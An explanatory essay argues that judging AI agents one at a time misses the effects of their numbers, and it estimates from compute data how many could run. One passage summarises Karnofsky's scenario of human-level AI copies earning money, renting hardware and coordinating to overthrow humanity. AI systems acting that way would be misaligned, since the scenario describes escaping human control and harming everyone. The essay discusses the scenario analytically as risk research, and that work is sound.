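# When human-level AI agents outnumber people: why comparing one agent with one human is not enough

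## Why might billions of agents be a problem if each is no worse than a person?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little supervision. People who want to know whether such a system is safe usually examine one agent at a time, asking what it can do, how often it goes wrong, and how that compares with a person doing the same work. This per-agent comparison judges AI agents by whether one agent is more dangerous or disruptive than one human. It is a fair test for many purposes, and a hospital choosing between a human clerk and a software clerk may need little more. It is weaker as a defense of general-purpose agents as a whole, because anyone with enough computers can copy an agent, which is impossible with a person.

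### The argument, and the step that fails

Written out, the defense runs as follows.

1. Society already lives with about eight billion humans, each of whom can turn to a wide range of tasks, acts mostly without a supervisor, and makes mistakes. Some of them mean harm.
2. An AI agent at or below the human level, in ability and in danger, is no worse than one of these humans.
3. So society can live with any one such agent.
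4. So society may permit such agents.

If 1 and 2 are true, 3 is hard to reject. But 4 doesn't follow from 3, because 4 permits any number of agents. Even if each agent would be tolerable when added alone to the world as it is now, all of them together might not be.

A hypothetical town shows how numbers alone can cause a problem. It has a million residents, one in a thousand of them files a lawsuit each year, and the town court can hear 1,000 cases a year, so the court just keeps up. Then another million people move in, each just as likely to sue as the original residents. The court now receives 2,000 cases a year, and its backlog grows by 1,000 annually.

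The argument is still persuasive, probably because it has the same form as the old puzzle about the heap of sand. If society can bear some number of actors, it seems able to bear one more, but applying that rule repeatedly leads to the absurd conclusion that it can bear any number. The evidence in premise 1 covers only about eight billion people and the fairly slow growth that led to that number. It is weak evidence that society could bear eighty billion actors, and even weaker evidence that it could bear reaching that number in a few years.

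A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that the world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 without bringing down courts or police forces, because many of the added people became judges and police officers and nearly all of them paid taxes. In the invented town, some of the second million would become judges, and agents might do court work too. So the gap between 3 and 4 shows that the defense is missing a premise, not that large numbers are intolerable. The missing premise is that society's capacity to absorb the harm and the workload will grow about as fast as the number of agents. That may be true in one part of society and false in another, and nobody can check it by examining a single agent.

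### What a copy is

A model is a set of billions or trillions of numbers, which developers adjust during training until the model does well at its tasks. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, but developers do not have to repeat it for each user. Running the trained model to get an output is called inference, and the compute used for this is inference compute. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are somewhat shorter than a word on average, so the number of tokens gives a rough idea of how much work an agent is doing.

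A copy is one running session of a trained model. Two copies can do unrelated jobs for unrelated customers while using the same weights. Adding a second copy takes more inference compute but no more training, and that copy starts with every skill the first had at the end of training.

### Where the comparison arises

The comparison between one agent and one person comes up most naturally in discussions of proposals to limit what each AI system can do. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) makes one of the most detailed of these proposals. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, and his essay argues that governments should stop companies from building artificial general intelligence. The term often just means "human-level AI", but Aguirre defines it by three properties: autonomy (how independently a system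 acts), generality (how wide a range of tasks it covers) and intelligence (how competent it is at them). Existing systems can have one property without the others, as with a self-driving car that is autonomous but can only drive, or a chess program that plays brilliantly but can do nothing else. Full artificial general intelligence would have all three at or above the level of top human experts, and Aguirre argues that this combination poses the most acute risks.

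Aguirre remarks that high autonomy, generality and intelligence together are "currently unique to humans". A skeptic could ask why, if billions of people already have this dangerous combination, anyone should worry about a machine that has it to no greater degree than an ordinary person.

Aguirre's scheme allows such machines. Its strictest rules apply to systems that are general, autonomous and as capable as experts. A "weak" agent, meaning roughly one below expert level at its intended tasks, could qualify for a safe harbor, under which its maker would face ordinary liability for faults instead of strict liability for any harm. The essay's example is a capable and trustworthy but limited personal assistant. Its developer would still have to register it and submit a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. But the scheme would not ban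 it, and Aguirre expects hard limits to hold AI's general capability at "approximately human level".

None of this limits how many such assistants there may be. A regulator could ask about numbers when reviewing a safety case, but the scheme's tiers depend on what a system can do and how much compute goes into it, so the same tier covers ten copies and ten billion. Even a strictly enforced limit on each system's capability would therefore not limit the number of systems. It would be unfair to attribute the per-agent comparison to Aguirre, who warns about "vast numbers of active nonhuman agents" and counts the scaling-up of machines that act like people among the risks that remain even if nobody ever builds the full version.

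### "Human-level" is an assumption

Aguirre also explains why "human level" is a poor measure. People's abilities differ enormously, so there is no single level to reach, and a machine can be far better than people at one task and much worse at another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call AI capabilities "jagged" because of this unevenness across tasks. Leading systems answered expert-level science questions and wrote working code, but had trouble counting the objects in a picture, reasoning about physical space, or recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work.

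Agents' uneven abilities are also improving quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, so the typical person can no longer seriously compete with them on that kind of work.

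A human-level agent, by stipulation, can do about what an ordinary person working at a computer can do. This assumption favors the defense, because agents much more capable than people might well not satisfy premise 2, and then the argument would fail regardless of how many agents there were.

### How the numbers argument developed

The worry about copying is much older than language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers learned to reproduce a particular person's brain in software before they learned to design an artificial intelligence from scratch. He called the result an upload. Uploads are an unusually clear case for thinking about numbers, because an upload by definition behaves as the original person would, so there is no dispute about whether it is at human level.

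In a section headed "A Population Explosion?", Hanson argued that uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build new brains and bodies for them, given the money. His example is an upload who is a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, and because she has no strong feelings about having copies, she agrees as long as the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, until the pay for contract lawyers has dropped to about the lowest that any one such upload will accept. A few willing people are enough to start this. There are then more contract lawyers than before, a large share of them are the same woman, and many of the previous ones are out of work, even though no copy has done anything that an honest professional wouldn't do. Hanson added, almost in passing, that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification.

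Hanson did not think this was a catastrophe. He argued that total wealth should rise, and that governments would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to ban them. He thought an uprising was unlikely if uploads lived and worked among everyone else. His analogy was that short people could in principle murder all the tall people tonight, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because no one could say which group would be next.

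In September 1998 Hanson announced a formal model of the idea, under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. A later version of the paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), takes a standard equation for economic output and splits the labor term in two:

$$L = H + U$$

Here *H* is the work people do, and *U* is the work of machines that can replace a person. Human population grows at a fixed rate, 1.5 percent a year in the worked example. The machine population grows as fast as the demand for labor requires, in what the paper calls an "intelligence population explosion". With Hanson's figures, world output goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. Part of that speedup comes from computer prices, which halve every two years in the example, and part from a workforce that no longer depends on births. The model assumes firms can produce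 machine workers instantly, which exaggerates the pace, since chip factories and power stations take years to build. Even without that simplification, the asymmetry between *H* and *U* remains as long as building a machine takes less time than raising an adult.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extended the scenario to a whole society of brain emulations, or "ems". In this society, an employer trains one em for a job and copies it a million times. Most ems are temporary copies that end after a short task. One vote per em "works badly", so Hanson suggests weighting votes by how fast each em runs.

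Hanson's claims about psychology apply poorly to the agents of 2026. Companies did not make these agents by scanning people, and there is little reason to expect them to share a lawyer's views on what makes a life worth living. Hanson also usually assumes competitive markets with light regulation, but governments might regulate more heavily. His argument about cost still applies, because it depends on only two facts, that an extra copy is cheap compared with an extra trained adult and that the copy arrives already trained.

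### Acting together, or just acting

The 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* extends the numbers argument to the defeat of humanity. Its author, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and published it on his blog, Cold Takes. He supposes an AI that can do whatever a human working remotely can do. Training such an AI takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains it can use the same compute to run a huge number of copies as soon as training ends. The copies earn money to rent more hardware. They also research how to use the hardware more efficiently, so that it can run more copies. Karnofsky compares the outcome to a vast and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet. That population would be alarming even though each member was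 only human.

The essay openly assumes, though, that the AI systems, like the aliens in the comparison, are hostile and "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". It leaves the question of why they would do so for later. Much of its reasoning depends on that premise. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would balance one another. He replies that only the total number of AIs relative to humans matters, which is right only if the AIs are all on one side.

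Hanson's phrase came back in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, a podcast interview that Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published in July 2023. Wiblin described a "population explosion" after which 99 percent of the thoughts on Earth might take place on computer chips, and thought it a shame that people had so rarely made the sheer-numbers argument. He put some of the blame on himself and others who had talked so much about superintelligence. Karnofsky answered that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. (His human is a flattering one: he has the AIs match "the most capable humans", which is well above the level in premise 2.)

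Two claims are easy to confuse because both start from copying and neither requires superintelligence. Karnofsky's claim is that large numbers of human-level agents are dangerous if they act together against people. The second, which Hanson's lawyer illustrates, is that large numbers matter even if every agent behaves as an ordinary person would. Someone who relies on the per-agent comparison can reply to Karnofsky that an agent plotting to overthrow humanity is worse than an ordinary person, so it fails premise 2 and the defense never covered it. That reply doesn't work against the second claim, which assumes premise 2 is true. The second claim would also hold if the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want were completely solved, because an obedient agent that files a lawful complaint for its user still adds to the number of complaints.

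Karnofsky gives reasons to think the harms of ordinary behavior are smaller. In Cold Takes, he sets aside unemployment, unrest and misinformation as real but lesser concerns, because civilization went through world wars and drastic changes in how people live over the past century without seeming to come close to collapse. In the interview, he describes a good outcome in which there are a great many AIs and the law-abiding ones keep the dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them, much as happens with people now. If order works that way, the ratio of good actors to bad may matter more than the total number. But he also says that a world of very capable AIs doing exactly what humans want would be "very scary", mostly because everything would happen too fast and because whoever was ahead, or least cautious, could gain a great deal of power.

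Past resilience is also least reassuring when it comes to speed. A newborn human takes about two decades to become someone who holds a job, signs contracts and takes a neighbor to court. A government that counts this year's births knows roughly how many eighteen-year-olds it will have in eighteen years, and it can build schools and hire judges in the meantime. Upload copies, as Hanson pointed out in 1994, "do not need to be raised to adulthood and then trained in some profession". The same is true of AI agents. Starting another copy takes moments if hardware is available, and a single company can decide to start a million of them.

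## How many human-level agents could be running, and how soon?

Hardware limits how many agents can run at once, so their number is the answer to a division:

$$N = \frac{C}{c}$$

Here *C* is the available inference compute, and *c* is the compute one agent uses while it works. Engineers usually state both in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication. A data center that can do 10²⁰ operations a second could run a million agents that need 10¹⁴ each.

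AI companies publish little about how much compute they have, and no one knows how much a human-level agent will need. So people estimate *C* from the compute used to train a model, a count of chips, or the tokens that companies process. They estimate *c* from the processing power of a human brain, the speed at which people think in words, or the number of tokens a model uses on a task that takes a person an hour. The answers can differ by a factor of thousands or more, depending on these choices.

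### Estimates from before the agents existed

We can estimate *C* by assuming, as Karnofsky does, that a developer reuses its training hardware to run copies. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made this estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He assumed that training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which requires hardware capable of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A model does roughly two operations per parameter (a number adjusted in training) to produce a token, and Davidson put the total for GPT-4 at 10¹² operations per token. The hardware could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second. He allowed ten tokens a second for everything a person thinks, says and writes, which gave 300,000 copies. He expected the same calculation to give 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6, if each had ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of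 the one before.

The footnotes to Karnofsky's 2022 essay on Cold Takes contain a similar calculation for a system that can do whatever a remote worker can. His figures come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute that advanced AI will need partly by analogy with the brain. He supposed that such a system arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations to train, and needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run:

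$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

The compute used in training could run about 300 million copies for a year each, which is around 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The number of copies the training hardware could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the hardware could run about 300 million at once. If it took 100 days, the hardware could run more than a billion.

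Karnofsky assumed that running each agent would take a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run lowers the number of agents to 30 million. He points out that using central assumptions throughout would raise the number instead, because AI would arrive later, after a larger training run.

Suppose a company finishes a 100-day training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030. It then has hardware capable of about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. If ten words a second counts as one person, the population this hardware could run depends on *c* as follows.

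| Assumption about running cost | Agents in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in step with training compute, at GPT-3's ratio | about 8,000 |
| One agent needs as much compute as a human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | about 23 million |
| Cost per token stays near GPT-4's | several billion |

Most estimates from 2024 put the AI workforce at the equivalent of tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of human professionals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected millions of copies by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

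So far, the computation needed per token has not risen the way assumed in the first row. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which is less than Davidson had assumed for GPT-4. But newer models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they produce more tokens per task, and low computation per token doesn't guarantee that an agent needs little computation overall.

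### A million fast copies in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025, follows a fictional leading company as it automates its own research. In a supplement on hardware, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that by the end of 2027 this company would have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute. With just 6 percent of its share, it would run about a million copies of an AI researcher at 50 times human thinking speed. (Dean's quarterly table has a lower figure for the same period, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, which is a bit over 30 times human speed on his yardstick.)

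Dean also worked out how a company can run fewer copies of a model to make each one faster. A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, along with the KV cache, which holds intermediate results from everything that copy has read and written so far. Copies on the same chip can share the parameters, but each needs its own cache, so adding copies fills up the memory and slows every copy down.

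Dean calculated that a company with a thousand units of an inference chip he expected to exist in 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The first option produces about 20 million tokens a second in total, and the second produces 1.35 million. Running copies faster therefore greatly reduces the total output of the same chips, so the number of copies means little without their speed.

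Dean's forecast was that the world would have AI chips equivalent to 18 million of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2024, by the end of 2025. The Decoder reported a count of 15 million in January 2026, which is slightly behind the forecast but close for a quantity that more than doubles every year.

### Seven million digital workers in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI asked how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with GPT-5 on existing hardware. It considered only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and it counted in worker-equivalents. One worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that matches one full-time human worker.

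The researchers first estimated in two ways how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day. OpenAI seemed to have about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. Dividing that by GPT-5's operations per token gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate, based on usage, was 20 trillion. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day at around 4,000 tokens each, and customers who connect their own software to the model added perhaps a quarter more. The combined median was 19 trillion tokens a day.

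Next they needed the number of tokens in a human workday. People think at around 380 words a minute, which over eight hours comes to about 240,000 tokens:

$$\frac{19\ \text{trillion}}{240{,}000} \approx 80\ \text{million workers}$$

This treats a GPT-5 token as worth the same as a token of human thought. To avoid that assumption, the researchers used software tasks from METR, an organization that tests AI models and records how long its tasks take people. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

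Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million agents, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The upper end is 750 times the lower, so the estimate is very uncertain. Still, 7 million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, though only about 0.2 percent of the world's working population.

An estimate based on the brain gives a much smaller number. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ a day could run only about 100,000 agents at that rate. (The researchers describe this as around 500 times smaller than their estimate, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is 70.) The estimates differ because they assume different amounts of computation per token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about eight tokens a second, so the brain uses about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations for each one. GPT-5 used at most 6 × 10¹¹, or about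 200 times fewer. A language model can write a passable memo with far less computation than a person's brain does while writing one, and much of what a brain does, such as seeing and keeping its balance, has nothing to do with memos. The brain is therefore a poor guide to how much computation an agent needs, at least for the tasks that agents can already do.

### Tens of millions to billions by the end of 2027

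For its next estimate, in October 2026, Epoch AI projected the number of agents directly instead of converting tokens into workers. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) counted each continuously running copy of a model as one agent. They started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips the industry could produce, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's recent high-end GB300. They then multiplied that number by the number of sessions one GB300 can serve at once.

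Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that about 30 to 170 million agents could run at once on frontier models. The low end comes from Claude Fable 5, a large Anthropic model that has a range of 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model from China.

The researchers then converted agents into workers by counting hours. A full-time employee works about 40 hours a week, and an agent that never stops works 168:

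$$\frac{168}{40} = 4.2$$

Li and Bye publish a figure of about 140 to 720 million full-time workers for the frontier range, which they round to 140 to 700 million. They get this by multiplying the number of agents by 4.2, so the unrounded range must be close to 33 to 171 million agents. The same multiplication converts the 1.9 billion cheaper agents to 8 billion workers, roughly the number of people alive. Even the lowest figure, 140 million, exceeds the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

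These figures would require every chip to run agents around the clock, which won't happen. Companies also need chips for training and research, and Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Dean estimates that in 2024 Google and Meta used about 70 percent of their AI chips for other things, mostly recommendation systems. Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that only 20 percent of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, there would be 7 to 34 million frontier agents, working as many hours as 28 to 144 million full-time workers.

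The number of agents that can run at once also depends heavily on how much text each one is working with. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how much text the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, as of late 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, another open Chinese model. These chips made up about 40 percent of global supply at the time. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, they could write 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens, which is more like an agent in the middle of a long job, they could write 500 million. The calculation assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second, so the chips could run roughly 570 million short sessions or 14 million long ones.

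The long-session figure may be too pessimistic. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyzes the chip industry, rebuilt its hardware benchmark around recorded coding-agent sessions. It describes real sessions as long, but with heavy reuse of text the model has already processed. Reuse saves calculation, though the cache that stores the earlier results still takes up memory.

### Why a worker-equivalent can mislead

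One objection to these estimates is that a unit of work has no standard number of tokens or hours, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a note to its 2025 estimate. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use in thinking about it, but it may use several times as many as a person on a programming problem. The same 19 trillion tokens a day could therefore represent the work of far more translators than programmers.

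01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there could be 6.8 million digital employees. Their output in code and documents could match that of 68 million to 680 million people. But an agent was no faster than a person at operating ordinary desktop software, and sometimes slower. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the time, completed 72.7 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of this kind of work, against 72.4 percent for people, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Newer models may need fewer steps, but they will still have to wait for slow programs to respond.

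Counting hours avoids the problem with tokens but assumes that an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's. Li and Bye say that they compare only hours, and that agents can work much faster than people but with varying quality. Quality is currently a limitation. In a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Kelly Hong tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

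The objection is strongest against totals such as "8 billion workers", which no single task could justify. It does less damage to the argument about numbers, because much of what strains an institution is not a full day's work. A letter of complaint takes a person an afternoon and a model perhaps a few thousand tokens. For that kind of output, a worker-equivalent based on programming tasks would understate what agents can do. (Whether a million copies add up to a million workers is a separate problem, since copies may duplicate one another's work.)

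### How fast the ceiling is rising

The capacity to run agents is growing quickly, though different measures give different rates. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total computing power of the accumulated stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock should eventually slow to about the same rate, since recent sales make up most of the stock. That rate may not hold, however. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

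Growth in raw computing power understates growth in the capacity to run agents. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated in November 2026 that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The calculation used chip sales and an index that also covers memory and the links between chips. At that rate, the number of agents that hardware can support would grow about 21-fold in two years, while the human population in Hanson's worked example, growing at 1.5 percent a year, would increase by 3 percent.

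Better software adds to this. Stewart reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent per quarter over the past three years. At that rate, the cost falls to 8 percent of its original level in a year. This is a thirteenfold drop, and four times the pace at which DNA sequencing got cheaper. Multiplying thirteen by the growth in hardware would count better chips twice, because they already account for part of the fall in cost.

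Human-level is a fixed level of capability, so the fall in cost at a fixed level matters more here than the cost of the newest models. Developers tend to spend their savings on larger and more capable systems, so the number of frontier agents grows more slowly than the number at any given level. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.9 billion agents are 30 to 60 times as many as Claude Fable 5's, and a thirteenfold annual fall in cost closes a gap of that size in about a year and a half. If the trend holds, and if the number of agents per chip roughly follows price, hardware that can now run tens of millions of agents as good as Fable 5 could run billions of them by the middle of 2028. This projection relies heavily on a three-year trend, but the trend would have to slow drastically for the number to stay in the tens of millions.

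### What could hold it back

Memory is the tightest hardware limit for now, and agents add to the strain because they work with so much text at once. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents mostly reread text they have already seen, and that the caches this requires could worsen the existing memory shortage. Agents also need more ordinary processors than chatbots do, to run the browsers, programs and tests they use. Quartz (2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD sees the ratio of ordinary processors to AI chips moving toward one to one, up from one to four or one to eight for chatbots.

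The 15 million H100-equivalents that The Decoder reported at the start of 2026 drew over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Dean projected 60 gigawatts by the end of 2027, 50 of them in the United States, or about 3.5 percent of the country's generating capacity. That share is manageable, but the grid has to deliver the power to particular places, and power stations take a long time to build. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports on a hardware benchmark whose main measure is therefore the number of agents a system can serve per megawatt. Nvidia's Blackwell chips did much better on this measure than the previous generation, so a fixed supply of power can still support a growing number of agents.

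Chips also have to be installed before they can be used. Li and Bye warn that data center construction and other delays could push back when the hardware comes online, so the chips shipped through 2027 might well not all be running until 2028.

Capital spending on AI is already near a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI argues that a sharp acceleration in the production of compute would require dramatic changes in the economy. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic alone spent nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. But no company can triple its spending every year for long unless its customers eventually pay for it.

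Li and Bye treat those customers as the key uncertainty. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Selling just a fifth of the projected compute at current prices would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion. So demand would have to grow much faster than it has, or prices would have to fall, or many chips would sit idle. A fall in prices seems most likely, since they are already falling quickly, and it would also let more people afford large numbers of agents.

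Earlier, in May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage instead, especially for agents working on long texts. It estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grew 3.4-fold. The introduction to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), last updated in November, still describes demand as outstripping supply. A glut in 2027 is a guess, unlike the shortage, which has been observed. The two forecasts are compatible, since a shortage in 2026 prompts companies to order the chips that might cause a glut the following year.

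### How many are running now

The estimates above all describe how many agents the hardware could run, but nobody has a count of the agents in use. MIT Media Lab points out that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks human employment but has no framework for measuring AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents the technical and safety features of agents that companies have deployed, but not how many copies of each are running.

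Data on token use does exist. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many models, so it can track who uses what. Downing reports that, by OpenRouter's figures, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion. Agents had overtaken people there only in February 2026. The gap exaggerates how much more work agents do, because most of those tokens come from rereading, for which model providers charge a reduced rate. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers, who took up agents sooner than everyone else.

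Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which allows a rough estimate for one large employer. Epoch AI assumes 25 tokens are read for each one written, so this is about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. On the METR-based measure of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, each employee has the equivalent of between an eighth of an assistant and slightly more than one.

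A similar calculation for the whole world gives a rough estimate. The newsletter Exponential View put the tokens processed by all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, a figure that Epoch AI cited in May 2026. That is about 440 trillion a day. If models process 8 to 25 input tokens for each output token, they were generating 17 to 49 trillion output tokens a day. At 800,000 to 8 million tokens per workday, that is about 2 million to 60 million worker-equivalents. Much of this output was chat replies or summaries shown above search results, so agents accounted for only part of the total, though that part has probably grown a good deal since.

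## How many people is a million copies worth?

Multiplying the number of copies by 4.2 to get full-time workers assumes that a million copies do a million times as much useful work as one. Sometimes they do far less. The effective population is the number of humans who would have the same effect as a given number of copies, after allowing for speed, hours, duplication and coordination. It can be many times the number of copies or a small fraction of it, depending on what the copies are doing.

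In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei imagined millions of copies of one model that could each work on an unrelated task or, if needed, all work together as people would. These two arrangements scale very differently. A million copies answering a million customers don't have to wait for one another, so their work adds up. But if they all try to cure one disease, many will be waiting for results, and many will have the same idea at the same time.

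### Speed, sharing and no training period

Suppose a person takes four hours to write a letter of complaint and a model uses 4,000 tokens to write one. At 45 tokens a second, the slower of Dean's two settings, a copy finishes the letter in about 90 seconds, 160 times faster than the person. A million copies would produce letters as fast as 160 million people, or nearly 700 million if the people work 40 hours a week and the copies never stop.

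Copies also skip the training period, as Hanson's uploads did, and need little introduction to the project. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that new copies can start with identical weights and background text, and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) built small organizations of agents in which any agent could read a colleague's entire working record, an arrangement few human offices have.

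Copies don't automatically share what they learn, though. Today's agents generally keep the same weights while they work, so one copy has to write down what it has learned and the others have to read it. Sharing this way still helps. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours on each of 12 tasks that a program could score automatically. On a task of classifying the points in a network, ten agents with a shared forum scored 79.0 on average, while the best of ten agents working alone scored 69.1. The same pattern appeared in eight of the 12 tasks.

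### Work that has to happen in order

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a calculation, and the same limit applies to workers. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, and *N* workers can split the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}$$

If a job would take one worker 100 days, and ten of those days go to steps that each depend on the one before, then *s* is 0.1. Ten copies finish the job 5.3 times as fast as one worker, a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a million finish it just under 10 times as fast. Adding more copies can't raise the speedup above 10, because the ten days of sequential work remain.

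Faster thinking can shorten those days if they are spent thinking. At 50 times human speed, ten days of reasoning take about five hours. But faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster in a dish. People often slow the work too. The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, runs fewer agents in parallel than he used to because "it's only so much my mind can review!"

Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work in organizations of up to nine agents, and found that these scored about the same as a single agent using the same number of tokens, in about a third of the time. They calculated the times from the work done instead of measuring them with a clock. If all nine agents took part, Amdahl's law implies that a quarter of the job was sequential, so even a much larger organization could never be more than four times as fast as one agent. This estimate is rough because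 communication also slowed the organizations down, and Amdahl's law leaves that out.

### Stepping on toes

Amdahl's law assumes that workers on the divisible part never repeat one another. Economists who study growth drop that assumption for research, where two teams can easily make the same discovery. In models that follow the work of Charles Jones, the pace of discovery rises with the number of researchers as

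$$\text{output} \propto N^{\lambda}$$

An exponent *λ* (lambda) of 1 would mean that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Jones called it the "stepping on toes" effect when *λ* is below 1. If *λ* is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and a million make them 1,000 times as fast as one. Two years of new hardware might support 21 times as many agents, but at this *λ* they would speed up research by a factor of only 4.6.

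A million people would also get in one another's way, so an exponent below 1 doesn't by itself make a copy worth less than a person. The effective population depends on how the exponent for copies compares with the one for people. If the exponent is 0.5 for people and 0.4 for copies, a million copies match about 63,000 people. If it is 0.6 for copies, they match about 16 million. These exponents are only illustrations, and nobody has good measurements of either for AI agents, but at this scale a small difference between them greatly changes the result.

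Copies can share information easily, which should raise their exponent, but they are also similar, which should lower it. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive. The agents could have told one another their plans, but over half chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

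Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure this kind of redundancy with a formula from survey statistics:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two agents' answers, and *N*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent answers that would carry as much information. With a correlation of 0.01, a million agents are worth 100 independent ones. In the experiments, 30 agents that debated a set of hard multiple-choice questions gave no more varied answers than one agent. Most of the models were small, and four-choice questions leave little room for variety, so this is close to a worst case. A lack of variety also does no harm when the agents agree on the correct answer.

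The exponent also affects how a company should run its agents. Dean could run either 440,000 copies or 1,000 copies that are each 30 times as fast. The larger group can handle about 15 times as many letters, because that work depends on total tokens. But if *λ* is 0.5 and research output rises in proportion to speed, the 1,000 fast copies do about 40 percent more research than the 440,000 slow ones.

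### Epoch AI's argument for a ceiling

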